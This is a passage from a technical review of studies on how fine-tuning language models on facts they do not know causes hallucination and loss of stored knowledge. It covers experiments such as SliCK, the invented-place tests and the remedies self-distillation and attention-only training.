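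A fine-tuning step changes this mixture. For a given example, let s_rel be how much the subject token helps to move the prediction from its current value towards the correct answer, and p_rel how much the question token helps. The step changes the attention on the subject in proportion to

s_rel − p_rel

Attention to the subject usually rises when the fact is well stored, because the subject then helps more than the question wording. It can fall when the fact is weakly stored, because the wording may then be the better guide. The question token is the same for every subject, so a training step that shifts attention away from one person's name in an occupation question does so in all occupation questions, including those about people whose jobs the model has stored. In the proof, an answer goes wrong once attention on the subject drops to d / S(s, r, a) or below, where d is a constant. This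 threshold is higher for weakly stored facts, so a smaller loss of attention hides them.

The team took training questions from PopQA, a set of questions about popular and obscure subjects. One asks for Edwin Wallock's occupation, and the answer is "actor". If the model has stored almost nothing about him, the word "occupation" predicts "actor" better than his name does, so the training step teaches the model to rely on that word. The model may then also answer "actor" when asked for a journalist's occupation.

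The test on real language models was designed to detect whether a model had learned to give the most common answer regardless of the subject. The team took questions about countries, sports and occupations from PopQA and kept only those with the most common answer of each type (USA, soccer and actor). They split these questions into two training sets, one about well-known subjects and one about obscure subjects like Wallock. They then tested the models only on questions with other answers, so a model that had learned to reply "actor" to every occupation question would get all of those wrong.

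Training on well-known subjects gave 44.5% accuracy, against 37.4% for obscure ones. The two sets had the same mixture of question types and answers, so the two models' blind guesses were identical, and the difference must come from how much each model relied on guessing. Llama 7B also attended more to the subject after training on the well-known set, as the one-layer analysis predicts. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions but differed on the less popular ones. This rules out the explanation that each training set helps most with questions like its own, and suggests that training on famous people is better even for answering questions about obscure ones.

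Fine-tuning on either set beat prompting the base model without examples, which scored 20.1%. Even fine-tuning on obscure facts did much better, at least by this measure, which counts an answer in the wrong format as an error.

Here the model has the fact but a habit of guessing gets in the way of recalling it, which differs slightly from the mechanism Schulman described. Strictly speaking, the errors are failures of recall, not fabrications. But the same training examples could produce both, and because the experiment did not include abstention, it doesn't show what these models would have done on questions they had no basis for answering.

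### Tests on newer models

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, looked for the loss of attention in newer models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university, and used further pre-training to teach the model the details of 2,000 of them. They used half of those 2,000 for known training questions and the other half for the test. The model did not see the remaining 1,000 until fine-tuning.

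When all the training questions about one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on test questions about that attribute fell by more than half. The model's attention to people's names declined as the share of unknown examples rose. For the same number of unknown examples, accuracy fell much further if the training set contained no known examples of that attribute. Ghosal and colleagues' analysis would explain this, since known examples push attention back towards the name. Another possible explanation is that the model learns to guess blindly on some types of question but not others. If every question about degree subjects concerns an unknown person, the model can tell from the wording alone that guessing works best, but in a mixed set it has to use the name to determine whether it can recall the answer.

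The harm also depended more on the wording of the question than on its meaning. After training on a reasoning task about unknown people, the model lost about 17% on a task with similar wording and a different meaning, but only about 7% on one with the same meaning and different wording. One would expect this if the question's tokens trigger the habit.

It is less certain whether attention causes the errors. Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its values before fine-tuning, and errors fell substantially, both on the affected attribute and on a separate set of questions drawn from Wikidata. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to the subject fell further under the penalty while accuracy improved. The team attributes this to the penalty also blocking the gain in attention that known examples normally bring. That may be right, but attention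 to the subject and accuracy can still move in opposite directions, so reduced attention to the subject is probably not the only cause of these errors.

Dang and colleagues checked their main findings on models of up to 32 billion parameters and left those of 70 billion or more to future work. All their test questions concerned facts the model had already learned. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared learned guessing with other explanations on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They too measured hallucination only on facts the model already knew, counting a wrong answer only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, built on Ghosal and colleagues' result to develop a new training method, which they tested on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. But their trivia questions came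 with retrieved documents, so the model did not need to answer from memory.

None of these newer studies measures how a model replies when it never had the answer, which is when a blind guess would occur. The direct evidence for blind guessing still comes from two seven-billion-parameter models, each fine-tuned for one narrow task at a time. A general assistant trains on many kinds of request at once, and it might learn a separate guess for each kind or a broader habit of always answering. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by repeating the experiment on a current model and checking whether the occupations it invents match the frequencies in the training data.

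## The experiment that varied the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned one base model on many versions of a question set, varying how many of the answers the model already knew. They then repeated the runs without the unknown examples, which Kang and colleagues did not try.

### Grading questions by how reliably the model recalls the answer

The team first had to grade every question by how reliably the base model could answer it. Their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), uses ten different prompts for each question. Each prompt begins with four randomly chosen question-and-answer pairs of the same kind, so a question about someone's job follows four others about jobs. For each prompt, the model generates one greedy answer, taking the most probable token at every step, and sixteen sampled answers, picking tokens partly at random. This produces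 ten greedy and 160 sampled answers per question.

The category depends only on G, the fraction of greedy answers that are correct, and S, the fraction of sampled answers that are correct.

| Category | Rule | Example from the paper | Base model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | G = 1 | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes every time | 24% |
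| MaybeKnown | G between 0 and 1 | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy answers include Belmopan and Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | G = 0, S above 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | G = 0, S = 0 | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas | 36% |

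HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown all count as Known. An answer is correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a known fact could be mislabelled Unknown. The team checked 100 answers that failed to match and found that 90 were wrong. The other 10 were paraphrases, or were more or less specific than the reference. Later tests also supported the Unknown label, since the fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of Unknown test questions correctly.

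WeaklyKnown is a less reliable category, because a model that knew nothing about Scott McGrew could easily guess a common occupation such as "journalist" once in 160 samples.

### One model, 6,142 examples and fifty passes

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions built from entries in the Wikidata database. It covers 24 relations, such as "place of birth" and "capital". The team picked 12 of them at random for training and the main test.

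The researchers considered using invented facts, which a model cannot have stored, but saw two problems. Questions about invented people would leave out the common case in which the model has some information about a person but lacks a particular detail. Attaching a false detail to a real person, such as a London birthplace for Barack Obama, could contradict a stored fact instead of adding a new one.

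Every training set had 6,142 examples, and the share of Unknown examples ranged from none to all. The team kept that share the same in every relation, so a set with more Unknown examples did not also have more questions about, say, birthplaces. They also removed training examples that overlapped with the test set. They updated all the weights of PaLM 2-S over 50 epochs, or passes through the training set.

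The researchers compared the model at two points in each run. The first was the early-stopping point, the epoch with the highest accuracy on a separate set of development questions, which came after five to ten epochs. The second was the end of all 50 epochs, by which time the model reproduced every training answer. The main runs used one learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment), but a larger and a smaller one led to the same conclusions.

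### Slow learning and late harm

Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown examples in the training set rose, at every length of training. This alone doesn't show that Unknown examples do harm. The size of the set was fixed, so each Unknown example replaced a Known one, and accuracy could have fallen because the model had fewer useful examples.

The team separated these explanations by deleting the Unknown examples without replacing them. For example, a set with 25% Unknown examples was reduced to its Known 75%. At early stopping, deleting the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, the models trained on the full sets were clearly less accurate than those trained on the reduced sets, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples in the full set.

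The timing follows from the model learning Unknown examples more slowly than Known ones. At early stopping, it could reproduce most of the Known training answers but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. As it learned more of the Unknown answers, its test accuracy declined. With a training set that was half Known and half Unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Models trained only on Known examples lost very little accuracy over the same 50 epochs, so long training alone can't explain the decline.

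### The regression

To measure the effect of each kind of learned example, Gekhman and colleagues recorded test accuracy after every epoch, together with the number of Known and Unknown training answers the model could then reproduce. They fitted a straight-line formula to these records:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (N_kn / |D|) − 8.3 · (N_unk / |D|)

N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has learned, and |D| is the size of the training set. Accuracy is in percent.

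If the model has learned all the Known examples in the half-and-half set and none of the Unknown ones, N_kn / |D| is 0.5 and the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6. If it then learns the Unknown examples as well, the formula subtracts 4.15, which more than cancels the 3.65 gained from the Known examples and brings the result down to 36.4.

Both predictions are about 2.4 points below the measured 43.0% and 38.8%, but the predicted fall of 4.15 points nearly matches the measured 4.2. The formula fits less well for a model that has learned a training set made up entirely of Unknown examples, where it predicts 28.6% and the measured figure was 25.8%.

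The formula fits the data well overall, accounting for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). But many of the data points come from successive epochs of the same runs, so they are not independent, and the R² probably overstates how precisely the experiment established the relationship. The comparison in which the team deleted the Unknown examples is stronger evidence that they cause harm.

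### Seven unseen relations

The team also tested the models on relations that were absent from training. They dropped five of the 12 remaining relations because these were too close to ones in the training set. For instance, place of death may draw on the same knowledge as place of birth. The other seven included who wrote a book, who founded an organisation and who owns a company.

On these questions, the coefficient was −3.0 for learned Unknown examples and +3.2 for learned Known examples, with a starting value of 36.2. When half the training examples are Unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 37.8% if the model has learned only the Known examples and 36.3% if it has learned all of them. Across all the training sets, accuracy fell by up to 6 points on the unseen relations and by up to 14 points on the familiar ones.

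Learning where obscure places are can make a model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues take this as support for the view that the model learns to give answers that aren't based on what it knows. The result fits that view, since a habit of guessing could carry over from one kind of question to another. But the same result could occur if weight changes during fine-tuning damaged other kinds of stored facts. Kaplan and colleagues, who reproduced the fall in accuracy with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, attribute it to this interference.

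### Which examples train best

In another set of runs, the team trained the model on examples from a single category and, for comparison, on a mixed set in the natural proportions. The table gives test accuracy in percent at early stopping and after 50 epochs.

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
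| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

Long training on Unknown examples alone caused the largest loss. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% at early stopping to 55.8% at the end of training, although the base model had answered each of them correctly with all ten prompts. The test set contained 2,464 of these questions, so the model answered roughly 980 fewer correctly by the end. Training on WeaklyKnown examples caused a similar but smaller loss, as one would expect if some of them were really unknown.

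Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall accuracy. It did better than training on HighlyKnown examples mainly because it helped with MaybeKnown test questions. A model trained only on the facts it knows best apparently gets little practice at producing answers that it recalls with some prompts but not others. At early stopping, the natural mixture did about as well as MaybeKnown examples alone, so a training set may need only some MaybeKnown examples. But the mixture lost more accuracy with further training, probably because over half of its examples were WeaklyKnown or Unknown.

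This finding seems compatible with that of Ghosal and colleagues, who compared only two groups and found that training on famous subjects worked better than training on obscure ones. In both studies, training on the most weakly stored facts did worse than training on firmly stored ones. Gekhman and colleagues add that the best training examples may be facts stored slightly less firmly than the ones the model knows best. Their result is also evidence against a strong version of the idea that fine-tuning teaches only style, because the answers had the same format in all these sets, yet the choice of facts changed how much stored knowledge the model could use.

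*Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that training on MaybeKnown examples can also weaken a model's recall of facts it knew well. The team applied SliCK to two open models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B, trained each on its own MaybeKnown examples and then graded all the questions again. About 21% of Qwen2's HighlyKnown facts had dropped to a lower category, as had 14% of Llama 3's. Most of these facts became MaybeKnown, so the models could still recall them with some prompts. Some facts would change category even without training, because the prompts and samples are random. To check for this, the team graded a model that had not been fine-tuned twice, and they concluded that fine-tuning had caused a significant portion of the changes.

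Some facts also moved upwards, with 3.4% of Qwen2's Unknown facts and 8.3% of Llama 3's becoming MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown after training, even though the training set contained no Unknown examples. Li and colleagues suggest that the models worked some of these out from related facts. Training could also have made it easier for the models to recall facts they had already stored, in which case some facts labelled Unknown were not unknown to the models.

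### What the fall in accuracy measures

Gekhman and colleagues define hallucination as a fine-tuned model's wrong answer to a question the base model could answer. They use overall test accuracy as a proxy for it, reasoning that no model will learn the Unknown test answers from training on other facts. Any difference in accuracy between two fine-tuned models must then come mostly from questions the base model knew. The results by category support this, since the large losses were on HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions.

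However, these are failures to recall stored facts, and Schulman and Goldberg were mainly concerned with invented answers about facts the model had never stored. A third of the test questions were Unknown, and the models got nearly all of them wrong whatever their training. Those wrong answers were fabrications, but we can learn little from them about the effect of fine-tuning, because every training answer in the main runs was a fact and the models saw no examples of declining to answer. The model trained on the half-and-half set answered 100% of the test questions at both early stopping and 50 epochs, though it did decline some questions in a separate run with "I don't know" labels. A model that always answers can't become more willing to answer, so the experiment could not detect the loss of abstention that the knowledge-gap account predicts.

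The experiment shows, with good controls, that learning unknown facts can make a model wrongly answer questions it used to get right. The model may have picked up a habit of guessing, or its stored facts may have been damaged. Gekhman and colleagues count both cases as hallucination and leave forgetting to later research.

Most of the harm came from overfitting, in which a model keeps getting better on its training examples while getting worse on others. Early stopping is therefore an easy remedy. Developers only need to track accuracy on held-out questions and stop training when it peaks, without having to know which examples are unknown to the model. When half the training examples were unknown, stopping early preserved about four points of accuracy.

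Early stopping is harder to apply to a general assistant, because performance on different tasks may peak at different times. A model might need more training on code after its factual accuracy has begun to fall. Early stopping also prevents the model from learning most of the new facts, which is a problem if the developer wanted to teach them. It avoids most of the damage, but it doesn't make Unknown examples as useful as Known ones. Even with early stopping, the all-Unknown set gave 37.5% accuracy, six points below the natural mixture.

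The study used only one model, partly because repeating the work on several models would have been expensive. Grading the dataset took more than 15 million runs of the model.

### Shorter training on multiple-choice questions

A different experiment from the same year found harm after only three epochs. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, up to 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law. They first asked each base model the questions, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and then built three training sets of equal size:

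- questions the model had answered correctly, with the correct answers;
- questions it had answered wrongly, with the correct answers;
- the same wrongly answered questions, with the model's own wrong answers.

Each set also included explanations of the answers and an equal share of general instruction data. Models trained on questions they had already answered correctly did better than those trained on correct answers they had not known. The average gap was about 11 points on new questions from the same source and almost 15 on two groups of MMLU questions, one in the same subject and one in other subjects. Part of this gap could arise because the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder.

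The model's own wrong answers provide a fairer comparison because the questions are identical. Training on them gave accuracy 5 to 10 points higher on average than training on the correct answers. This supports the claim that what matters in a training answer is how it relates to what the model has stored. A more exact test of Schulman and Goldberg's argument would use arbitrary false answers, whereas these were answers the model already tended to give.

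The multiple-choice format allows another explanation. When a training set contains only questions the model got wrong, the correct option is never the model's first choice, so the model can lower its loss by learning to avoid its first choice. That would lower its accuracy on questions where its first choice is right. After such training, Llama 2 7B answered only 31% of the MMLU history questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. An open question, such as where someone was born, doesn't allow this shortcut, so the gaps may not be the same size for ordinary factual answers.

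In another run, Ren and colleagues kept the correct answers but added to each question the facts needed to answer it. Average accuracy across three of the models rose from 35.6% to 42.8%. Because the models still trained on the same questions but no longer had to supply the facts from memory, the rise suggests that the missing knowledge caused much of the harm.

Training on some mixture of the model's own wrong answers and correct answers it hadn't known usually worked better than training on either alone. The team suggests that training only on answers the model already favours makes its predictions too concentrated on single options. Across 96 fine-tuned models, those whose ranking of the options had changed least from the base model's tended to perform better, though for Llama 2 7B this relationship was weak and not statistically significant.

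### Different shares in newer models

Dang and colleagues also used their invented people to vary the share of unknown facts. They replaced between 5% and 100% of the training examples about one attribute, such as degree subject, with examples about people the model had never seen. They kept the other three attributes entirely known. Accuracy on the changed attribute fell slowly at first, then sharply once most of its training examples were unknown. Accuracy on a separate set of Wikidata questions followed the same pattern. They report closely matching results when training on EntityQuestions instead of invented people.

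The team trained these models for three epochs by default, a number it chose as typical of ordinary practice, so unknown facts can do harm in far fewer than 50 epochs. The early collapse in recall that Zucchet and colleagues saw in their small model also suggests this, and mixing old facts into the fine-tuning data only partly prevented that collapse. The neutral effect that Gekhman and colleagues found at early stopping may depend on the model, the learning rate or the mixture of examples. The number of epochs alone is a poor guide to harm, and developers would still need to check accuracy on facts the model knew before fine-tuning.

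Becker and colleagues ran the closest test in ordinary assistant data, and also trained their models on examples of refusal. They edited the longer answers in Open Assistant to make three versions, in which Qwen3-4B-Base knew all, half or none of the claims that required knowledge. Each version had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and used other language models to check each claim against Wikipedia.

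| Known claims in training answers | Biographies refused, of 500 | True claims in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Each training set had the same number of refusals, so the difference in how often the models refused must come from the other answers. If those answers contain only known claims, refusing is the only response the model is trained to give when it lacks the facts. Adding unknown claims also trains it to answer confidently in that situation. This result is much closer to what Schulman predicted than a fall in recall would be, because the models could refuse and those trained on unknown claims almost never did.

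The model trained only on known claims was more accurate but made fewer true claims in its biographies, 2,679 compared with 4,268 for the half-known version. Some of the rise in the percentage of true claims may also reflect which people it refused to describe, since refusing the obscure ones leaves easier biographies. On descriptions of 500 other people, places and things, the pattern was similar but weaker, with 97, 45 and 22 refusals. The training answers also differed in how many claims they contained, averaging 16.5 in the fully known version and 12.6 in the fully unknown one. The team ran this comparison on only one base model and one dataset.

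## Learned guessing or damaged memory

Schulman's argument does not by itself predict that fine-tuning will make a model forget what it knew. Both functions he described output the stored fact when there is one, and they differ only when there is none. But most of the experiments so far found errors about facts that the base model could recall. There must be another reason why a model that always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind might later name someone else.

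Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations. One is that the model learns a habit of answering, because every training example contains an answer. Its answers then depend less on what it has stored, even for questions it could have answered from memory. If this explanation is right, they expect any unknown facts to do about the same damage, whatever their subjects are called.

Another explanation is limited capacity. A model has a fixed number of weights, so new facts may push out old ones. If so, the damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. The team favours a third explanation, interference, in which the model stores facts about similar subjects in overlapping patterns, so storing a new fact distorts the related ones. The damage should then fall mainly on subjects that resemble the new ones. All three mechanisms could operate at once.

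### A fall of fifteen points

The team first reproduced the drop in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024. They sorted questions with the same method, SliCK, but kept only the two extreme categories, training on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown examples. The questions covered four relations: a place's country, a country's capital, and a work's language and country of origin. They tested on other HighlyKnown questions about the same relations.

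Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on the test questions peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown examples, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended at 85–86% with the unknown examples and 95–97% without them.

Accuracy fell more on less firmly stored facts, with the small model dropping from 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown questions. On WeaklyKnown questions, though, training on HighlyKnown facts alone lowered accuracy more than training on the mixed set did. The model answered about 15–17% of these questions correctly before fine-tuning, about 14% after the mixed set, and only 4–5% after HighlyKnown facts alone. Removing unknown examples therefore doesn't protect every stored fact. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on firmly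 stored facts makes weakly stored ones harder to retrieve.

### Bergadena and random identifiers

To distinguish between the three explanations, the team invented places and assigned each a real country at random. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The team always asked which country a place was in, and varied the number of new facts from a thousand to a million.

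The model learned all the new facts in every run, whichever kind of name they used. But training on a million name-like places reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on identifiers reduced it by 0 to 4 points at every scale. The results barely changed when the team used invented country names or random labels as answers instead of real countries. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with a million name-like places and by about 4 with a million identifiers.

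This is good evidence that limited capacity was not the cause of these losses, since a million facts fitted into the model with little harm. That result is unsurprising, because each answer is one of fewer than 256 countries and so takes less than eight bits to specify. A million answers therefore take less than eight million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion weights. Capacity could still matter for a model much closer to its limit.

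The team then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity to measure how closely the base model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They also trained a simple classifier to estimate from the representation the probability that a name belonged to a city. The classifier gave real cities an average probability of 0.91.

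| Name of the new place | Similarity to real cities | Estimated probability of being a city | Fall in accuracy after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage rises with similarity at every step. Since the similarities come from the base model, fine-tuning cannot have produced them.

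### How storing one fact can change another

Kaplan and colleagues explain this pattern by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory, a matrix that turns a representation of the subject into a score for each possible answer. Write k_x for the vector that represents subject x, called its key, and u_y for the vector that represents answer y. If f(x) is the stored answer for x, the memory is a sum over all stored subjects:

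W = Σₓ u_f(x) k_xᵀ

When a question about x arrives, every answer y gets a score, and the model outputs the answer with the highest:

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

For Milan, the term that stores "Milan is in Italy" contributes most, because Milan's key matches itself exactly. Other stored places also contribute, in proportion to how much their keys overlap with Milan's.

Fine-tuning on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the same matrix. With the usual loss, one training step of size η adds

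ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

Here ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer. The step raises the score of Greece and lowers the scores of the answers the model would otherwise have given. Applying the change to Milan's key gives its effect on the score of any answer y for Milan:

change in s_y(Milan) = η ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

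The angle brackets denote the inner product, which equals cosine similarity for keys of length 1. The first product depends only on the answers and the second only on the two places. Suppose the step raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1. If the keys overlap by 0.7, it also raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.7, although no training example mentions Milan. With an overlap of 0.05, the score for Milan would rise by only 0.05.

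The model gets Milan wrong only when some other country overtakes Italy, which usually takes many new facts. Their pushes go towards different countries and partly cancel, leaving a random disturbance. Its variance is at most a constant times η²S/d, where d is the number of dimensions of the vectors and

S = Σⱼ ⟨k_j, k_Milan⟩² = (number of new facts) × (mean squared overlap with Milan)

If Italy led the next country by a margin m before fine-tuning, then

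probability of forgetting Milan ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, their overlap with Milan and the size of the training steps. It should be rarer for facts with a large margin, which fits the bigger losses on MaybeKnown questions.

The team claims only that the formula predicts which conditions do more damage, not how much. Their own measurements conflict with even that claim. They call the overlap between identifiers and real places negligible but measured it at 0.45. A million identifiers with that overlap make S at least 200,000, whereas 10,000 name-like places can't make it more than 10,000, because no overlap exceeds 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of about 4 points and the names a drop of 10.3. One possible reason is that vectors inside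 a language model often share a large common component, which raises every similarity without making subjects easier to confuse. If so, the formula needs a measure of overlap that leaves this component out.

The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but they moved. In the first epoch, the representations of real places shifted by about 5% (one minus the cosine similarity to their old positions), whichever kind of name the invented places had. The shift then stopped when the invented places had identifiers, but reached about 11% when they had name-like names. The real places also moved away from the invented ones. Kaplan and colleagues interpret this as new places displacing their neighbours. That is plausible, but it is a different process from Greece's score leaking into Milan's.

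### Two ways to limit the damage

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each token separately and appears to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. One remedy is to freeze the feed-forward parts and update only attention. The other, self-distillation, updates all the weights but penalises changes in the model's predictions. The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original question set.

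| What the team trained | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, without unknown facts in the data | not applicable | 95.8% |

Training only the attention part of a model protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. The model still learned the question format and answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. This suits a developer who wants to change how a model answers without adding to its knowledge. However, according to an appendix on the larger models, updating the whole attention part is not enough, and old facts are protected only when a single component of it is updated. This contradicts the table, so the remedy needs to be checked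 on each model.

For self-distillation, the team first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and saved a frozen copy as the "teacher". They then trained on known and unknown facts together with the loss

loss = task loss + λ · KL(teacher ‖ student)

The student is the model in training. The second term grows as the student's probabilities for each token move away from the teacher's. The team set λ to 1. A larger value protected old facts better but slowed the learning of new ones.

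Restricting weight changes was less effective. With several such methods, including LoRA and a penalty on distance from the earlier weights, accuracy on known facts ended between 80% and 83%. In the associative-memory picture, limiting the size of a weight change does not direct it away from Milan. In the experiment with 10,000 invented names, applying the self-distillation penalty to just the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position was enough. Applying it to 76 random tokens gave no benefit. The likely tokens probably include the competing countries, whose relative probabilities have to stay the same.

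Both remedies also helped on more ordinary data. The team fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, without sorting them into known and unknown. They tested it on 229 factual questions it had reliably answered before. Accuracy under standard training peaked at 86.9% after three epochs and fell to 79.5% after five. It ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training.

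Another model also compared replies to 200 instructions with reference answers. It preferred the fine-tuned model's replies 50.5% of the time after standard training, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training, compared with 38.8% for the base model. Repeated tests of the same base model differed by up to two points, so self-distillation was not clearly better than standard training on this test.

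The factual loss on Alpaca was also small when measured against the base model. Five epochs of standard training lowered its accuracy by 2.6 points from 82.1%, or about six questions out of 229. Standard training had the highest accuracy of any method after three epochs, so stopping there would have avoided the loss.

### Would a habit of guessing look different?

Kaplan and colleagues argue that their results are hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural explanation, because the identifiers exposed the model to just as many unknown facts as the name-like places did. This argument assumes that a habit of guessing would apply equally to every question. But a model can learn to guess in response to some cues and not others, just as some of Kang and colleagues' models learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions while still answering familiar ones.

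An identifier that begins with "Loc_" is a clear cue, so the model could learn to guess when it sees one without changing its answers about Milan. "Bergadena" offers no such cue, since the base model represents it much like a real city. Names with one or two pieces replaced fall in between. Guessing that depends on cues would therefore produce the same ranking of damage as interference, from 2.1 points for identifiers to 10.3 for name-like places.

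Interference still explains the late loss of known facts better than learned guessing does. Guessing lowers the training loss only while the model has not memorised the answers. By the end of these runs it had memorised nearly all of them, so ignoring the name of the place would have made its training answers worse. Yet its recall of other facts fell as it memorised the answers, and did not recover once the memorising was complete.

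In the attention-only run, the model learned almost none of the unknown answers, so it could have lowered its loss by guessing throughout training. If guessing readily spread to well-known facts, the model's accuracy on them should have fallen sharply, but it remained at 93.1%. Freezing the feed-forward layers may have prevented the model from learning to guess, though Ghosal and colleagues' analysis places that habit in attention, which was free to change.

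None of this tests Schulman and Goldberg's main claim, which is about questions the model could never answer. The appendices to Kaplan and colleagues' paper extend the tests to MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts, but none measures how the fine-tuned model answers new questions about unknown facts. The controlled training sets also contain no examples of abstention. A model trained on a million identifiers might still recall Milan perfectly but be more likely than before to invent a location for Benedict. It is also unclear whether either remedy would reduce such inventions.

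The best evidence on that question is still the biography experiment by Becker and colleagues, in which training on unknown claims made the models refuse far less often. Damaged memory can't easily explain this result, because a model that has lost access to some of its facts should refuse more often. There may well be two separate effects, with interference damaging recall of old facts and imitation making the model less likely to abstain.

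### Damage beyond the training questions

Gekhman and colleagues favoured a learned habit of guessing because, in their experiment, the harm spread in weaker form to relations absent from training, such as who owns a company. This is only weak evidence for now, because interference could also spread across relations. In the associative-memory formula, interference depends on the overlap between subjects, and Kaplan and colleagues found that invented places did nearly the same damage whether or not their answers were countries. Companies and hamlets presumably overlap less than hamlets and cities do, which would explain the smaller loss on unseen relations. Kaplan and colleagues did not test this, since their invented-place experiments used only one relation. A researcher could test it by measuring how closely each untrained subject resembles the training subjects and checking whether the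 harm is greatest for the closest ones.

Overlap between names does not seem to fully explain the damage in Dang and colleagues' November 2025 study of invented people. The researchers drew all the names from the same lists, so the names of known and unknown people were equally similar for every attribute. When they made all the training questions about birth years unknown, accuracy on known people's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%, and accuracy on degree subjects and universities fell by about a point. If resemblance between names determined the damage, accuracy on those other attributes should have fallen much more.

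Known examples of the other attributes remained in the training set and may have protected the model's accuracy on them. On a separate set of Wikidata questions, which had no such protection, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%, depending on which attribute the team made unknown. The interference account can explain these results if a key represents the name together with the question, because birth-year questions would then overlap mostly with other birth-year questions. But this version is much harder to distinguish from a habit of guessing triggered by the wording of the question.

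The damage also occurs outside supervised fine-tuning. Dang and colleagues joined the questions and answers into plain text and continued pre-training on it. The number of weight updates appeared to determine how much harm this did. With sixteen sequences per update, training on unknown birth years reduced accuracy on known ones from 65.5% to 56.0%. With one sequence per update, which meant far more updates, accuracy was 41.9% after training on known facts and 1.9% after training on unknown ones.

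Learning new facts can also make their answers significantly more probable in unrelated contexts, according to Dang and colleagues' summary of *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025). A habit of answering country questions with a guessed country would not explain why "Greece" became more likely in a sentence about something else. Interference explains it more directly, though a general rise in the probability of recently trained words would have a similar effect.

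### Lost facts and unreachable facts

"Forgetting" can mean that fine-tuning has erased a fact, or that the fact is still in the weights but the model no longer produces it. Calderon and colleagues found that even the strongest models often fail to recall facts they have stored. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the interference they found may disrupt recall without erasing the facts.

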